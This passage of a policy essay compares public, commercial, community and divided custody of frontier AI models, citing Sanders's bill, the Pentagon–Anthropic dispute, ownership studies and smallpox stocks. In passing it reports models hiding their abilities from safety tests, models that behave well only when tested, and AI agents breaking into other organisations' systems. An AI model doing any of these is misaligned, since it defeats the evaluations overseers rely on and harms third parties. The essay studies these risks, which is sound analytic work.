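One reply is to separate the roles, as Congress did in 1974. The commission that votes the shares could be independent of the agency that tests the models. In Sanders's bill, however, the commission would be part of the Treasury, which would also collect the shares and value those without a market price. Private ownership also creates conflicts of interest, since a company's managers and shareholders profit from a release. If the state held shares, it would become a second party with a financial interest in the release, although the bill would direct the state's representatives to put safety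 ahead of profit when the two conflict.

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, fears that companies would compete for the White House's favour instead of for customers. It also objects that a single shareholder owning half of every AI company would weaken competition between them. Weaker competition could improve safety, however, because a fund that owned half of two rivals would lose little when customers moved from one to the other, and so would have less reason to race.

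But Sanders's bill is meant to prevent the fund from using this advantage. It bars the commission from voting its shares in ways that coordinate how rival companies compete, or that have this effect. If the commission voted at both OpenAI and Anthropic for the same 90-day wait before a release, either company could argue that the vote was illegal, because the timing of a product is part of competition. To let the fund slow a race, a bill would need an exception for safety.

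### Political control of information

People increasingly get information from chatbots, so a government that controlled one could influence what they learn about the government. It could train the model to avoid embarrassing subjects, and it could search users' conversations for critics. Officials in a democracy may withhold information because it makes them look bad, as they did at Hanford when they kept quiet about contaminated fish.

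Governments can exert some of this influence without owning anything. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order covered government purchases, but a company that wants a federal contract may find it easier to change its model for all users.

Supporters of public custody can reply that private owners also have political views and can change their models without telling anyone. Many democracies fund public broadcasters but limit ministers' power over the programmes, and a public model could have similar protection. Openness would also help, because anyone with enough skill can test a copy of a model like Apertus for political bias, and a later government could not secretly alter the copies that people already have. Under a national security programme, outsiders would probably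 have no copy to test.

### Can the state hire people who understand it?

Public custody depends on officials who can judge safety for themselves, but Sanders's bill would make them hard to recruit. It caps the pay of the commission's staff at a federal rate below $200,000 a year, far less than leading AI companies pay experienced researchers. It also bars people who worked for a large AI company in the previous two years from becoming commissioners, and bars commissioners from joining one for five years after they leave. These restrictions reduce conflicts of interest, but they also exclude many of the people who know most about the models.

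The AEC solved this problem by hiring companies to do the work. It had excellent scientists, including some of the world's leading experts on radiation, and they understood that iodine was dangerous. But in 1949 neither they nor anyone else knew about the risk from milk. Better staff alone would not have prevented the Green Run, because people with the relevant skills helped to plan it. Telling farmers might have led someone to ask what would happen to the cows, although the farmers could not have known the answer.

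Governments can probably attract people with the skills to test frontier models, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done. Testing a model takes fewer people and much less computing than building one, so the argument that the state lacks the necessary skills is stronger against it operating models than against it inspecting them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The last objection is that public custody gives enormous power to whoever holds office. A dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic in early 2026 showed why each side feared leaving the final decision to the other.

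Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and the military was using its Claude models on classified networks. The dispute centred on the company's ban on using them for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involvement. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

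Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use, but that a private company should not decide which lawful actions the armed forces may take. Their concern was partly practical, because a commander who depends on a model needs to know that the supplier will not refuse a request or cut off access during an operation. It was also democratic, because voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, but have no say over Dario Amodei.

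Amodei replied that today's models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not prevent mass surveillance.

Officials threatened Anthropic with two penalties that were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as too dangerous to use and the other as too important to do without. They could declare it a risk to the military supply chain, which would push defence contractors to stop using its models for military work. Or they could use the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to compel the company to supply the government.

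Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving some of them up to six months to change suppliers. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which the government had previously reserved for companies connected with foreign adversaries. The same day OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified military networks. It accepted the standard of all lawful uses but said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

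Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate order based on a different law. As a private company, Anthropic could challenge the government in court, publish its reasons and continue selling to other customers. An office within the Pentagon could have done none of these things, although its staff could have refused illegal orders or complained to Congress.

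The dispute also suggests that contractors are poorly placed to refuse a government that owns the technology. General Electric's health staff at Hanford had the authority to decide when the plant could process fuel, yet the company agreed to the Green Run in 1949. Anthropic was in a stronger position to refuse because it owned the model and had many other customers. If the government had owned Claude and hired Anthropic to run it, the Pentagon could have looked for another contractor and kept the model.

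Sanders's commission would have somewhat more protection from a president than a government department has. Nominees would have to come from lists supplied by House and Senate leaders, at most four of the seven members could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But a party that controlled the White House and both chambers would control every list and could hold a majority. The protection from dismissal may not last either. In 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission who had the same statutory protection, and the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case.

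## Does the type of owner change how safely a technology is run?

Hanford is one plant and DuPont is one company, so neither can show whether public or commercial owners are safer in general. To find out, researchers need to compare many owners running the same kind of facility and account for the other differences between them. They have done this for power plants, hospitals, water utilities, nuclear reactors, irrigation canals and forests.

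### Public and private owners under the same law

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares how well public agencies and private firms obeyed two American environmental laws. Its Clean Air Act data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. Its Safe Drinking Water Act data cover 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Almost nine in ten of these utilities were public.

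They expected public agencies to do worse, for reasons that have little to do with competence. A private utility can usually recover the cost of a new filter by raising prices, but a public manager has to win political support for higher charges. Fines also work less well on an agency, because the people the law is meant to protect end up paying them. A regulator can't credibly threaten to close an agency that provides an essential service. Agencies also have political allies. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam, Congress exempted the project.

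The results matched the prediction.

| Measure | Average for all facilities | Difference at public facilities, as a share of that average |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals breaking Clean Air Act rules in a given year | Just over 11% | 9% more |
| Power plants and hospitals classed as high-priority violators in a given year | Just over 5% | 20% more |
| Health violations per water utility per year | 0.15 | 14% more |
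| Monitoring violations per water utility per year | 0.69 | 29% more |

A water utility commits a health violation if its water contains too much of a contaminant or it fails to use a required treatment. It commits a monitoring violation if it fails to test the water, report the results or inform the public. Konisky and Teodoro think monitoring violations are a better sign of how well a utility is managed, because a dirty river can be enough to cause a health violation.

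For power plants and hospitals, the differences are only about one percentage point. The 14% figure for water understates the difference because it divides the extra violations at a typical public utility by an average that the worst utilities pull up. The statistical model implies that a public utility has about 60% more health violations than an otherwise similar private one.

Regulators were also about 20% less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that had broken the law. They seemed less likely to take formal action against public water utilities too, but that result is weak, because chance would produce a gap that large about 18% of the time even if ownership made no difference.

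The main weakness of these findings is that public and private facilities may differ in ways the records don't capture. A city may own a water system because no company wanted it, and a public hospital may have to take on work that private hospitals can refuse. Konisky and Teodoro allowed for factors including size, past violations, water source and local incomes. But when they widened the Clean Air Act sample to all kinds of large polluters, the difference was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of water systems by Wallsten and Kosec (2008) concluded that ownership made little difference to compliance. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study's own analysis shows several differences between public and private systems, and that these broadly agree with their findings.

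The records also include only the violations that regulators know about. Konisky and Teodoro suspect that officials are more likely to overlook violations by public agencies, which would make the true gap wider. But a private company that concealed a hazard, as DuPont did with C8, would appear compliant in such data. The study is good evidence of how well owners follow existing rules, but much weaker evidence of how they handle dangers that no rule yet covers.

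Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), a summary of the research, presents privatisation as only one option. Because governments could also give public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply, the findings don't imply that they should sell their water systems.

### Reactors that changed hands

Comparing the same facility before and after a change of owner avoids some of these problems. In the late 1990s many American states opened their electricity markets to competition. Regulated utilities had owned the country's 103 nuclear reactors until then, and they sold almost half of them to independent power producers, according to Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*. Most of these sellers, though called "public utilities", were private companies whose prices a regulator set.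 The sales therefore changed the owners' incentives more than they changed the type of owner.

A regulated utility could generally recover its costs from customers, so it lost little when a reactor stood idle. An independent producer earns money only when it sells electricity. At $50 per megawatt-hour, it loses $1.2 million in sales each day a 1,000-megawatt reactor is shut down. Critics feared that this pressure would lead owners to cut corners, but it also gives them a reason to maintain a reactor well, because a serious fault can close it for months.

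Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested which effect was stronger by comparing the change in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with the change at those they kept. Unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction ("initiating events"), fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the sold reactors relative to the rest, though the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The sold reactors improved even though they spent more time running, when more can go wrong, and so produced much more electricity.

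Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, challenged the size of the improvement. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect on initiating events, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman defended her work in a published comment the same year. In her 2011 working paper, she had described the result more cautiously, writing that safety "did not deteriorate, and in some cases increased". That wording seems about right, given the dispute. The fear that profit-seeking owners would run reactors visibly less safely has little support, but the claim that they ran them more safely depends on contested choices about the data.

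Initiating events are also an awkward measure, because an owner who loses $1.2 million a day during a shutdown can reduce them either by preventing faults or by keeping the reactor running in doubtful cases when a more cautious operator would have stopped it. Fires are better evidence, since an owner can't reduce them by choosing to keep the reactor running.

Hausman points out that an owner's liability for a catastrophe is limited, which leaves it with too little private incentive to be careful, and she does not present her results as a case for leaving safety to the market. Her explanation of the improvement also depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Without one, a fault that doesn't damage the equipment might cost the owner nothing. She adds that the results may not hold for a plant about to close, because an owner with no future profits to protect may skip repairs.

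### How much depends on the regulator?

Research on nuclear plants suggests that regulators affect safety regardless of who owns the plant. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (*Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*) studied all American nuclear plants and found more safety incidents at those farther from the regulator's regional office. Staff at the distant plants also had less emergency training. Remote plants may differ in other ways, such as how easily they can recruit, but closer inspection of nearby plants is a plausible explanation.

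*Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors went on to have about 4% fewer reportable safety events per month when regulators had spent 10% longer reviewing their applications for an operating licence. Regulators did not assign long reviews at random, so the reactors that had them may have been safer for other reasons, although the result held after many statistical controls.

Local people can also monitor nuclear stations. French law requires local governments to help fund commissions that watch over the stations and keep residents informed. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, used differences in the commissions' budgets to study how the commissions affected the incidents reported between 2008 and 2015. A later version, *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, found that local monitoring made stations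 significantly better at reporting their own lapses but had little or no direct effect on safety.

This result complicates every study that counts reported incidents. A station that becomes more honest will report more incidents and appear to have become more dangerous. An owner with few reported incidents may be careful, or may be bad at noticing or disclosing them.

### Communities as owners

The best-known comparison of community and state management is Wai Fung Lam's *Governing Irrigation Systems in Nepal* (1998), which compared irrigation systems run by farmers with systems run by a government agency. The farmers' systems generally had canals in better condition, delivered water better and produced larger harvests. Elinor Ostrom, whose design principles for common institutions drew on similar cases, reached the same conclusion. The main doubt is whether the two groups had equally difficult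 jobs, since governments tend to take on larger schemes that farmers could not have built themselves.

A study of the Brazilian Amazon addresses this kind of doubt better. Indigenous peoples there gain full property rights only after the government formally approves their territory, a step called homologation. Baragwanath and Bayi (2020), in *Collective property rights reduce deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, used satellite data from 1982 to 2016 to compare land just inside the territories' borders with land just outside, which is likely to have similar soil and road access. Because the territories were approved at different times, Baragwanath and Bayi could also check whether the difference appeared only once a territory had its full rights.

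Deforestation was significantly lower inside Indigenous territories with full property rights, but not inside those without them. The average reduction was 66% compared with similar land outside, according to ENN's *Indigenous property rights protect the Amazon rainforest*. A follow-up by Baragwanath, Bayi and Shinde (2023), *Collective property rights lead to secondary forest growth in the Brazilian Amazon*, found that full rights also helped forest grow back.

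UC San Diego's *Indigenous property rights protect the Amazon rainforest* suggests one reason why legal title to land matters. Some outsiders illegally log or mine land to show that they are using it productively and so gain title to it. They have less to gain from clearing land that already has a recognised owner.

The border comparison may exaggerate how much forest the policy saved. If loggers who left a territory cut trees just across the border instead, the two sides would differ greatly even though the policy had saved no forest in the Amazon as a whole. The study also compares Indigenous land with and without full rights, so it doesn't show whether communities manage forest better than the state does. Those rights have little effect unless courts and police will enforce them.

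Research on forests has an advantage over the studies of water utilities and reactors because satellites can detect forest loss, so researchers don't have to rely on owners to report it.

### What would carry over to a poorly understood technology?

In all these cases, people understood the technology or resource fairly well and could measure at least some of the harm. Most also had an outside authority that could inspect, punish or enforce rights. Frontier AI models largely lack these conditions, so whether each finding applies to them needs to be considered separately.

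Regulators' reluctance to punish public agencies probably carries over to AI. Konisky and Teodoro attribute it to politics, and poorly understood models would not make a state AI laboratory easier to fine. They might make it harder, since the laboratory could argue that nobody had known what proper care was. The finding that public agencies break more rules is less certain to apply. It rests partly on the difficulty of raising money, which was not the problem at Hanford in 1949 and might not be one for an AI laboratory that the government regarded as vital to national security. The finding also assumes clear rules, such as the exact contaminant limits set for water utilities, which AI laboratories may not have.

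Hausman's result depends heavily on conditions that AI lacks. A damaged reactor stops producing electricity, so its owner loses money immediately. A model that can help criminals break into computers still serves ordinary customers just as well, so its owner loses nothing until somebody discovers the problem and takes the model offline. Reactor owners were also running plants that already existed, whereas AI companies earn much of their money by releasing new models before their rivals do. Hausman's warning about plants near closure may apply better to AI. Companies replace frontier models within months, so they have little reason to spend much on repairing an old one unless its successor is likely to have the same fault.

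The Amazon finding applies in part to powerful technologies. A community can use its right to keep others out of a forest without understanding how the forest works, and it could likewise refuse to hand over its recordings without understanding the model that a company wants to train on them. Territories without full rights saw no effect, which also suggests that communities need more than a consultative role. But the Indigenous owners were protecting land they lived on, whereas a community that held a powerful model might be protecting strangers.

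Closer inspection and longer reviews should help with AI only if the inspectors know what to look for. Reactor inspectors can check a valve against its specification, but nobody has a specification for a model's weights. The French result on reporting applies more easily to AI, because a company can disclose that its agents broke into another firm's systems even if it can't explain why.

### Small accidents and large ones

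All the nuclear studies use minor events to judge the risk of disasters, because disasters are too rare to compare. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear incidents and accidents, estimates 0.002 to 0.003 events per plant per year. At that rate, a group of 50 reactors would average about 1.3 events per decade, and a second group of 50 that was twice as dangerous would average about 2.5. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small in a single decade.

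Counting minor events makes sense if they rise and fall with major ones, and there is some evidence that they do in nuclear power. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found that safety improvements after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl reduced the number of events but did not significantly change how severity was distributed among the worst of them. The paper calls this disappointing, because safety measures should also stop small problems from growing. But it also means that an owner who halves the number of events can expect to roughly halve the number of disasters.

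AI has no comparable history. A company might eliminate thousands of embarrassing answers without changing the chance that a model does something catastrophic. It might even hide the danger, if the model learned in training to behave well whenever a test seemed to be under way. Outsiders would then learn almost nothing about the risk they care about most from an owner's record on small faults.

### Why nobody has compared AI custodians

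A study of AI like Konisky and Teodoro's would need many public, commercial and community owners of similar models. As far as outsiders know, companies own all the frontier models. Switzerland's Apertus is public, but it is so much weaker than GPT-6 Astra that any difference in safety between them could be due to their abilities instead of their owners. A study like Hausman's would need some frontier models to change owners while others kept theirs, and no government or community has yet taken one over from a company.

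Researchers would also need a long record of incidents that every custodian had kept in the same way. A simple count of disclosed incidents would be misleading, because a company that never looked for them would appear to have the best record. In 2026, Anthropic and Google each disclosed break-ins at three organisations, but the equal totals don't show which company searched harder or which has more incidents still to find.

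Researchers could already run a more modest study using open-weight models. A hospital, a ministry, a company and a volunteer group can all run the same model on their own computers, so only the custodian would differ. Researchers could measure how quickly each one fixes a known security flaw, how often it leaks users' data, and whether it reports planted faults. They could also follow systems that pass from one kind of owner to another. The study would test how well different owners look after a model of modest abilities, whose likely harms are mostly familiar.

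## Should there be one custodian, many, or divided custody?

Safety depends on how many custodians there are, as well as what type they are. Suppose that anyone who holds a certain dangerous AI model has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If ten holders decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes the model is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even if none of them is more careless or greedy than a single holder would be.

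### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this problem its name. It arises when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, whatever the other members think. In their model, each holder wants to act only if acting would benefit people overall, but sees the true benefit blurred by a random error. If the step is in fact harmful and each of *N* holders has a probability *p* of judging it beneficial, the probability that somebody takes it is:

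P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

This matters even when the harm is more than slight. If the errors follow a bell curve and the true value of the step is one standard deviation below zero, each holder has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the step to be beneficial. The chance that someone acts is about 50% with four holders and about 82% with ten.

Independent errors tend to cancel out in Condorcet's majority vote, but not when any holder can act alone. The most optimistic holder then decides for everybody, and a larger group is likely to contain a more extreme optimist.

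Many landowners in nineteenth-century Australia could have imported wild rabbits, but it took only one. Thomas Austin did so in 1859, thinking that a few rabbits could do little harm. The hydrogen bomb is a more debatable example. Until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know its mechanism, and each had kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite.

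A holder who knows about the curse can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before acting. Sensible auction bidders make a similar correction, because the winner is often the person who overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the required threshold for a simple case where steps are as likely to be good as bad. With two holders, each should act only if the apparent benefit is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four, the threshold rises to about 1. An AI company would struggle to apply this rule because it may not know how many rivals have secretly reached the same capability.

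The holders could also take a majority vote and abide by it, which removes the extreme optimist's power. But a vote among those able to act may be biased, because it excludes people who could have developed the ability but chose not to. A vote among frontier AI companies, for example, would leave out researchers who refused to build such models because they thought them too dangerous. It would also leave out almost everyone a release might harm.

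The main objection to discouraging people from acting alone is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues concede this and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would probably have voted against it. They answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable than harmful ones, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, builds on their concession.

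Ellsberg's case supports publishing a dangerous model less than it might seem to. He told the public what a custodian was doing, whereas someone who publishes a model's weights gives the public the technology itself. The law can protect an employee who reveals that a company hid a failed safety test without allowing that employee to post the model online.

### What a second key achieves

Divided custody reduces the danger of a mistaken release by requiring more than one party to agree, but it also makes it easier to block something useful. The table assumes that each party wrongly approves 5% of dangerous models and wrongly refuses 20% of good ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

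| Approval needed for a release | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a good model |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 20% |
| Any one of ten | 40% | Almost zero |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 36% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 10% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 6% |
| All ten | Almost zero | 89% |

A second key cuts mistaken releases from 5% to 0.25%, but it also means that only 64% of good models are released, because both parties must approve them. Bostrom and colleagues regard a veto as the same curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic party decides for everyone. They give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution that the others think would benefit the world.

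Requiring three approvals out of five works better on both counts than requiring two out of two. But it is hard to find five parties who are competent to judge a frontier model and whose mistakes are independent.

Shared blind spots can remove most of the benefit of a second key. Suppose both key-holders rely on the same safety test, and 4% of dangerous models pass it. Each key-holder also makes enough separate mistakes on the other dangerous models to bring its total error rate back to 5%. Both will then approve a dangerous model about 4% of the time, so the second key prevents only one in five of the mistaken releases that a single key-holder would allow. If their reasons for refusing good models are still independent, they will block 36% of good models, as many as they would without the shared blind spot.

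A model like GPT-6 Astra can hide its abilities from tests, so a regulator that read OpenAI's results, or ran similar tests itself, could easily be fooled along with the company. A second custodian is more useful if it has its own staff, methods and access to the model, perhaps through an embedded evaluator. It also needs to be free of the first custodian's incentives. Two directors who own shares in the same company, for example, may see the same danger and both prefer to overlook it.

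When holders can act alone, shared judgement does reduce the chance that one of them will be too optimistic. If all ten holders in the opening example relied on the same flawed test, at least one would release a dangerous model about 14% of the time instead of 40%. But if the test were wrong about a particular model, none of the ten could warn the others.

### The case for many centres

Elinor Ostrom and her husband Vincent favoured polycentric governance, in which many centres of authority make their own decisions within common rules. Each can try a different approach, copy what works elsewhere and object when another centre abuses its power. In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared police forces in American cities, where reformers wanted to merge small departments into large ones. In similar neighbourhoods, small departments generally served residents at least as well as large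 ones. Crime laboratories, however, worked more efficiently when a few served many departments.

The events of July 2026 give some support to the polycentric view. Hugging Face, a separate company with its own records, exposed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. METR's reviewers later disputed OpenAI's first account of the agents' motive. Residents near Hanford had no such outside check on the Green Run, because the government both ran the plant and held the measurements.

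*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay calling for more open AI research, argues from cases like these that fields such as medicine and aviation became safer because many skilled people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. The essay takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, but objects to a handful of companies deciding who may work on the most capable models. Its example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained.

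That episode gives a little support to both sides. Outsiders corrected the company quickly, which suggests that several centres of authority already exist. But they could object only because they had found out about the policy, and a policy of worsening answers without telling anyone is hard to detect.

The essay compares AI with the internet, where open protocols let people build new services without asking permission. It proposes a research commons with very large computers, access to leading models, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. The commons would have less money than the largest AI companies, but the essay suggests that this scarcity might push researchers towards ideas the companies overlook. It does not explain who would decide what the commons may publish, although the unilateralist's curse would apply to those decisions.

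Polycentric governance works best when a mistake mostly harms the centre that made it. Bali's rice farmers could safely experiment with planting schedules because, when one failed, a few of them lost only part of one year's crop. AI companies could similarly try ten ways of monitoring a model and copy the best, if they told each other the results. They cannot learn in the same way from ten separate decisions about publishing a model that helps people make biological weapons, because the first bad decision harms everyone.

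Custodians can therefore divide the work much as the police forces did. Many organisations can study models, test safeguards and criticise one another, while irreversible decisions require several of them to agree. This works only if the organisations that study a model have enough access to it to do useful work.

### Who gains when a company publishes the weights?

Publishing a model's weights lets more people study it than any other arrangement does, but it also makes each recipient a separate custodian. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that open-weight models are rapidly catching up with closed ones and have made new research possible. It also warns that users can get past a published model's safeguards through further training or carefully worded requests.

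| Person | With access only through the company | With a copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Can study the answers, and anything else the company chooses to show | Can examine and alter every weight, given enough computing power |
| Hospital or language community | Depends on the company's prices and rules | Can adapt the model, keep its data private and go on using the model if the company withdraws it |
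| Victim of a cyberattack | May find that safeguards block an urgent request | Can analyse the attack without permission |
| Criminal | Has to get past the safeguards, and may lose the account | Can remove the safeguards in private |
| Developer | Can correct or withdraw the model | Can publish a corrected version, but cannot replace the old copies |

Evidence from 2026 shows some of these gains. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyse the July attack after commercial models refused its requests. Other researchers can check Nick Cammarata's claims about the neurons of GPT-2 XL because OpenAI published that model's weights.

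Researchers can share what they learn from an open model, so one honest user may help millions of people who never download it. A criminal's gain does not spread this way, but a few criminals may still do great harm. If a million people download a model and only one in 10,000 wants to do harm with it, 100 such people have a copy that no company can monitor or shut down. The researchers' contribution could easily outweigh the damage if the model writes spam, but almost certainly not if it could help each of those 100 people start an epidemic.

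The first open release at each level of ability matters most, because a second open model of the same strength gives criminals little that they don't already have. If ten companies reach a dangerous capability and nine keep their weights closed, the tenth can still make the capability public by releasing its own. The caution of the other nine still has value if the tenth is months behind. Chinese developers, many of whom publish their weights, generally are that far behind. A company that discovers a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model could use those months to help defenders repair their systems before an open model catches up.

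Researchers can sometimes study a model in depth without published weights. A company could let university teams examine the weights on its own computers and cut off anyone who tried to take a copy. It could publish the weights once the teams and a public tester agreed that the danger was small. The drawback is that the company would choose its own critics, as OpenAI did when it invited METR. Published weights let people study a model even if its maker objects.

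### Two freezers of smallpox

The smallpox virus is the best-known case of divided custody over something that could kill people around the world. In the 1970s dozens of laboratories kept samples of it. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England, caught the disease and died. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but laboratories still had the virus.

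Her death strengthened the argument for fewer holders. Under pressure from the WHO, laboratories destroyed their samples or gave them up, and by 1984 only two declared collections remained. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The other was in Moscow until 1994, when Russia moved it to Vector, a research centre in Siberia.

Both countries are supposed to submit proposals for research on the live virus to a WHO committee of scientists for review. WHO inspectors also visit both laboratories regularly to check their safety. The WHO's member states have debated since the 1990s whether to destroy the remaining virus, but they have repeatedly postponed a decision because some scientists want to use it to develop tests, drugs and vaccines.

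No known smallpox outbreak has come from either collection since 1984. This is encouraging, but two laboratories over four decades are too small a sample to show how much the WHO's approval contributed. Having fewer holders also meant fewer freezers that could fail, and the two remaining laboratories had better containment than most of those that gave up their samples.

The arrangement is also weaker than a lock that needs two keys, because each laboratory has a complete stock of live smallpox virus and a leak from either would be enough to start an outbreak. The WHO can withhold approval for an experiment, but it does not control the stocks, and it would have to rely on diplomatic pressure if a government went ahead. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, the Soviet Union secretly produced smallpox for use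 in weapons while it was an official custodian. If he is right, a state broke international limits it had accepted, and the WHO did not find out.

The WHO also could not supervise smallpox stocks that everyone had forgotten. In July 2014, scientists clearing out a Food and Drug Administration storage room at the National Institutes of Health near Washington found six vials labelled as smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s. The CDC found live virus in two of the vials, and in 2015 it destroyed all six while WHO representatives watched. The official count of two collections had been wrong for 30 years, and the uncounted vials were in a country that held one of those collections.

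An AI company would find it even harder to account for every copy of a model. Someone can copy the weights in a few hours without anything going missing, and engineers routinely make backups. A custodian would need to record each copy from the day it finished training the model, because it could not prove by searching later that it had found them all.

Custody of existing stocks also does not prevent people from making new ones. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. A rival with enough chips could likewise train its own dangerous model without stealing anyone's weights, so an agreement on custody would also have to cover who may train new models.

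### Four designs for an AI project

Several proposals would put artificial general intelligence (AGI) under national or international control. AGI is a still hypothetical AI that could do essentially all the economically useful work people do. The proposals differ most in who would hold the model's weights and who could stop a release.

| Design | Who would hold the weights? | Who could stop a release? |
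|---|---|---|
| National project | One government, or a company working for it | That government |
| CERN for AI | An institution shared by several countries | Its member countries, on the advice of expert boards |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founding countries, each with an encrypted part | The United States alone, or any four of the nine |
| Open global investment | One or more companies | The company or the government of its host country |

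A national project, often called a "Manhattan Project for AI", gives one government sole custody. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the original Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Truman did not learn of it until President Roosevelt died. An American national project would also exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who live elsewhere. Their governments would have strong reasons to build rival projects, so the world might end up with several national custodians racing one another.

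#### CERN

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, shows that countries can share expensive equipment, but people who want a "CERN for AI" disagree about what it would do. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found five concepts behind the phrase. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes an institution that would research trustworthy general-purpose AI and eventually build some of the world's most advanced systems. Its first members would be European countries and trusted partners such as Canada. One expert board would check that the institution's work matched its mission and another would advise on scaling and deployment, but the member countries would keep ultimate control.

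The institution would cost an estimated €30–35 billion over its first three years, roughly a twentieth of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing power. At least a quarter of its resources would go to basic research on making AI reliable and understandable. That research could help every custodian, even if the institution never caught up with the leading companies. Bostrom worries most about the security of such a project, because staff from many countries would have access to the kind of secrets that physicists at CERN never had to protect. A CERN for AI also would not stop anyone else from building a dangerous model.

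#### Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network, gave its members unequal votes. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that it would keep a majority. Important decisions needed its support plus another 12.5% of the votes, so it had to persuade at least some Europeans. If members could not agree on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions.

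In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The United States accepted a temporary agreement that all the members would renegotiate, and from 1973 the new terms capped its share at 40%. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent within five years, which is good evidence that a shared project can move quickly. It is weaker evidence that a shared project can show restraint, because the members wanted to launch satellites as soon as they could and had no comparable reason to delay.

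Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author presents as work in progress, adapts this model to AI. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. The other founders would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Publishing weights or deploying a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Members would also agree to ban frontier training outside the project.

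The requirement that six founders approve matters more than the requirement for two-thirds of the votes. Companies could buy up to 23% of the project's shares but could not vote with them. If they bought the full 23% and the project counted only the remaining shares, the United States' 52% share would become about 68% of the votes, enough for a two-thirds majority without any other country's support. Yet the plan's draft treaty includes only the two-thirds requirement.

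Encryption would give the smaller founders a physical check as well as a legal one. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them. Forethought proposes this only "if technically feasible". A computer normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so if half of the project's computers were in the United States, as Forethought suggests, the American government might seize a usable copy while the model was running. Forethought therefore proposes giving the leaders of all the founding countries access to switches that could shut the computers down.

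#### Open global investment

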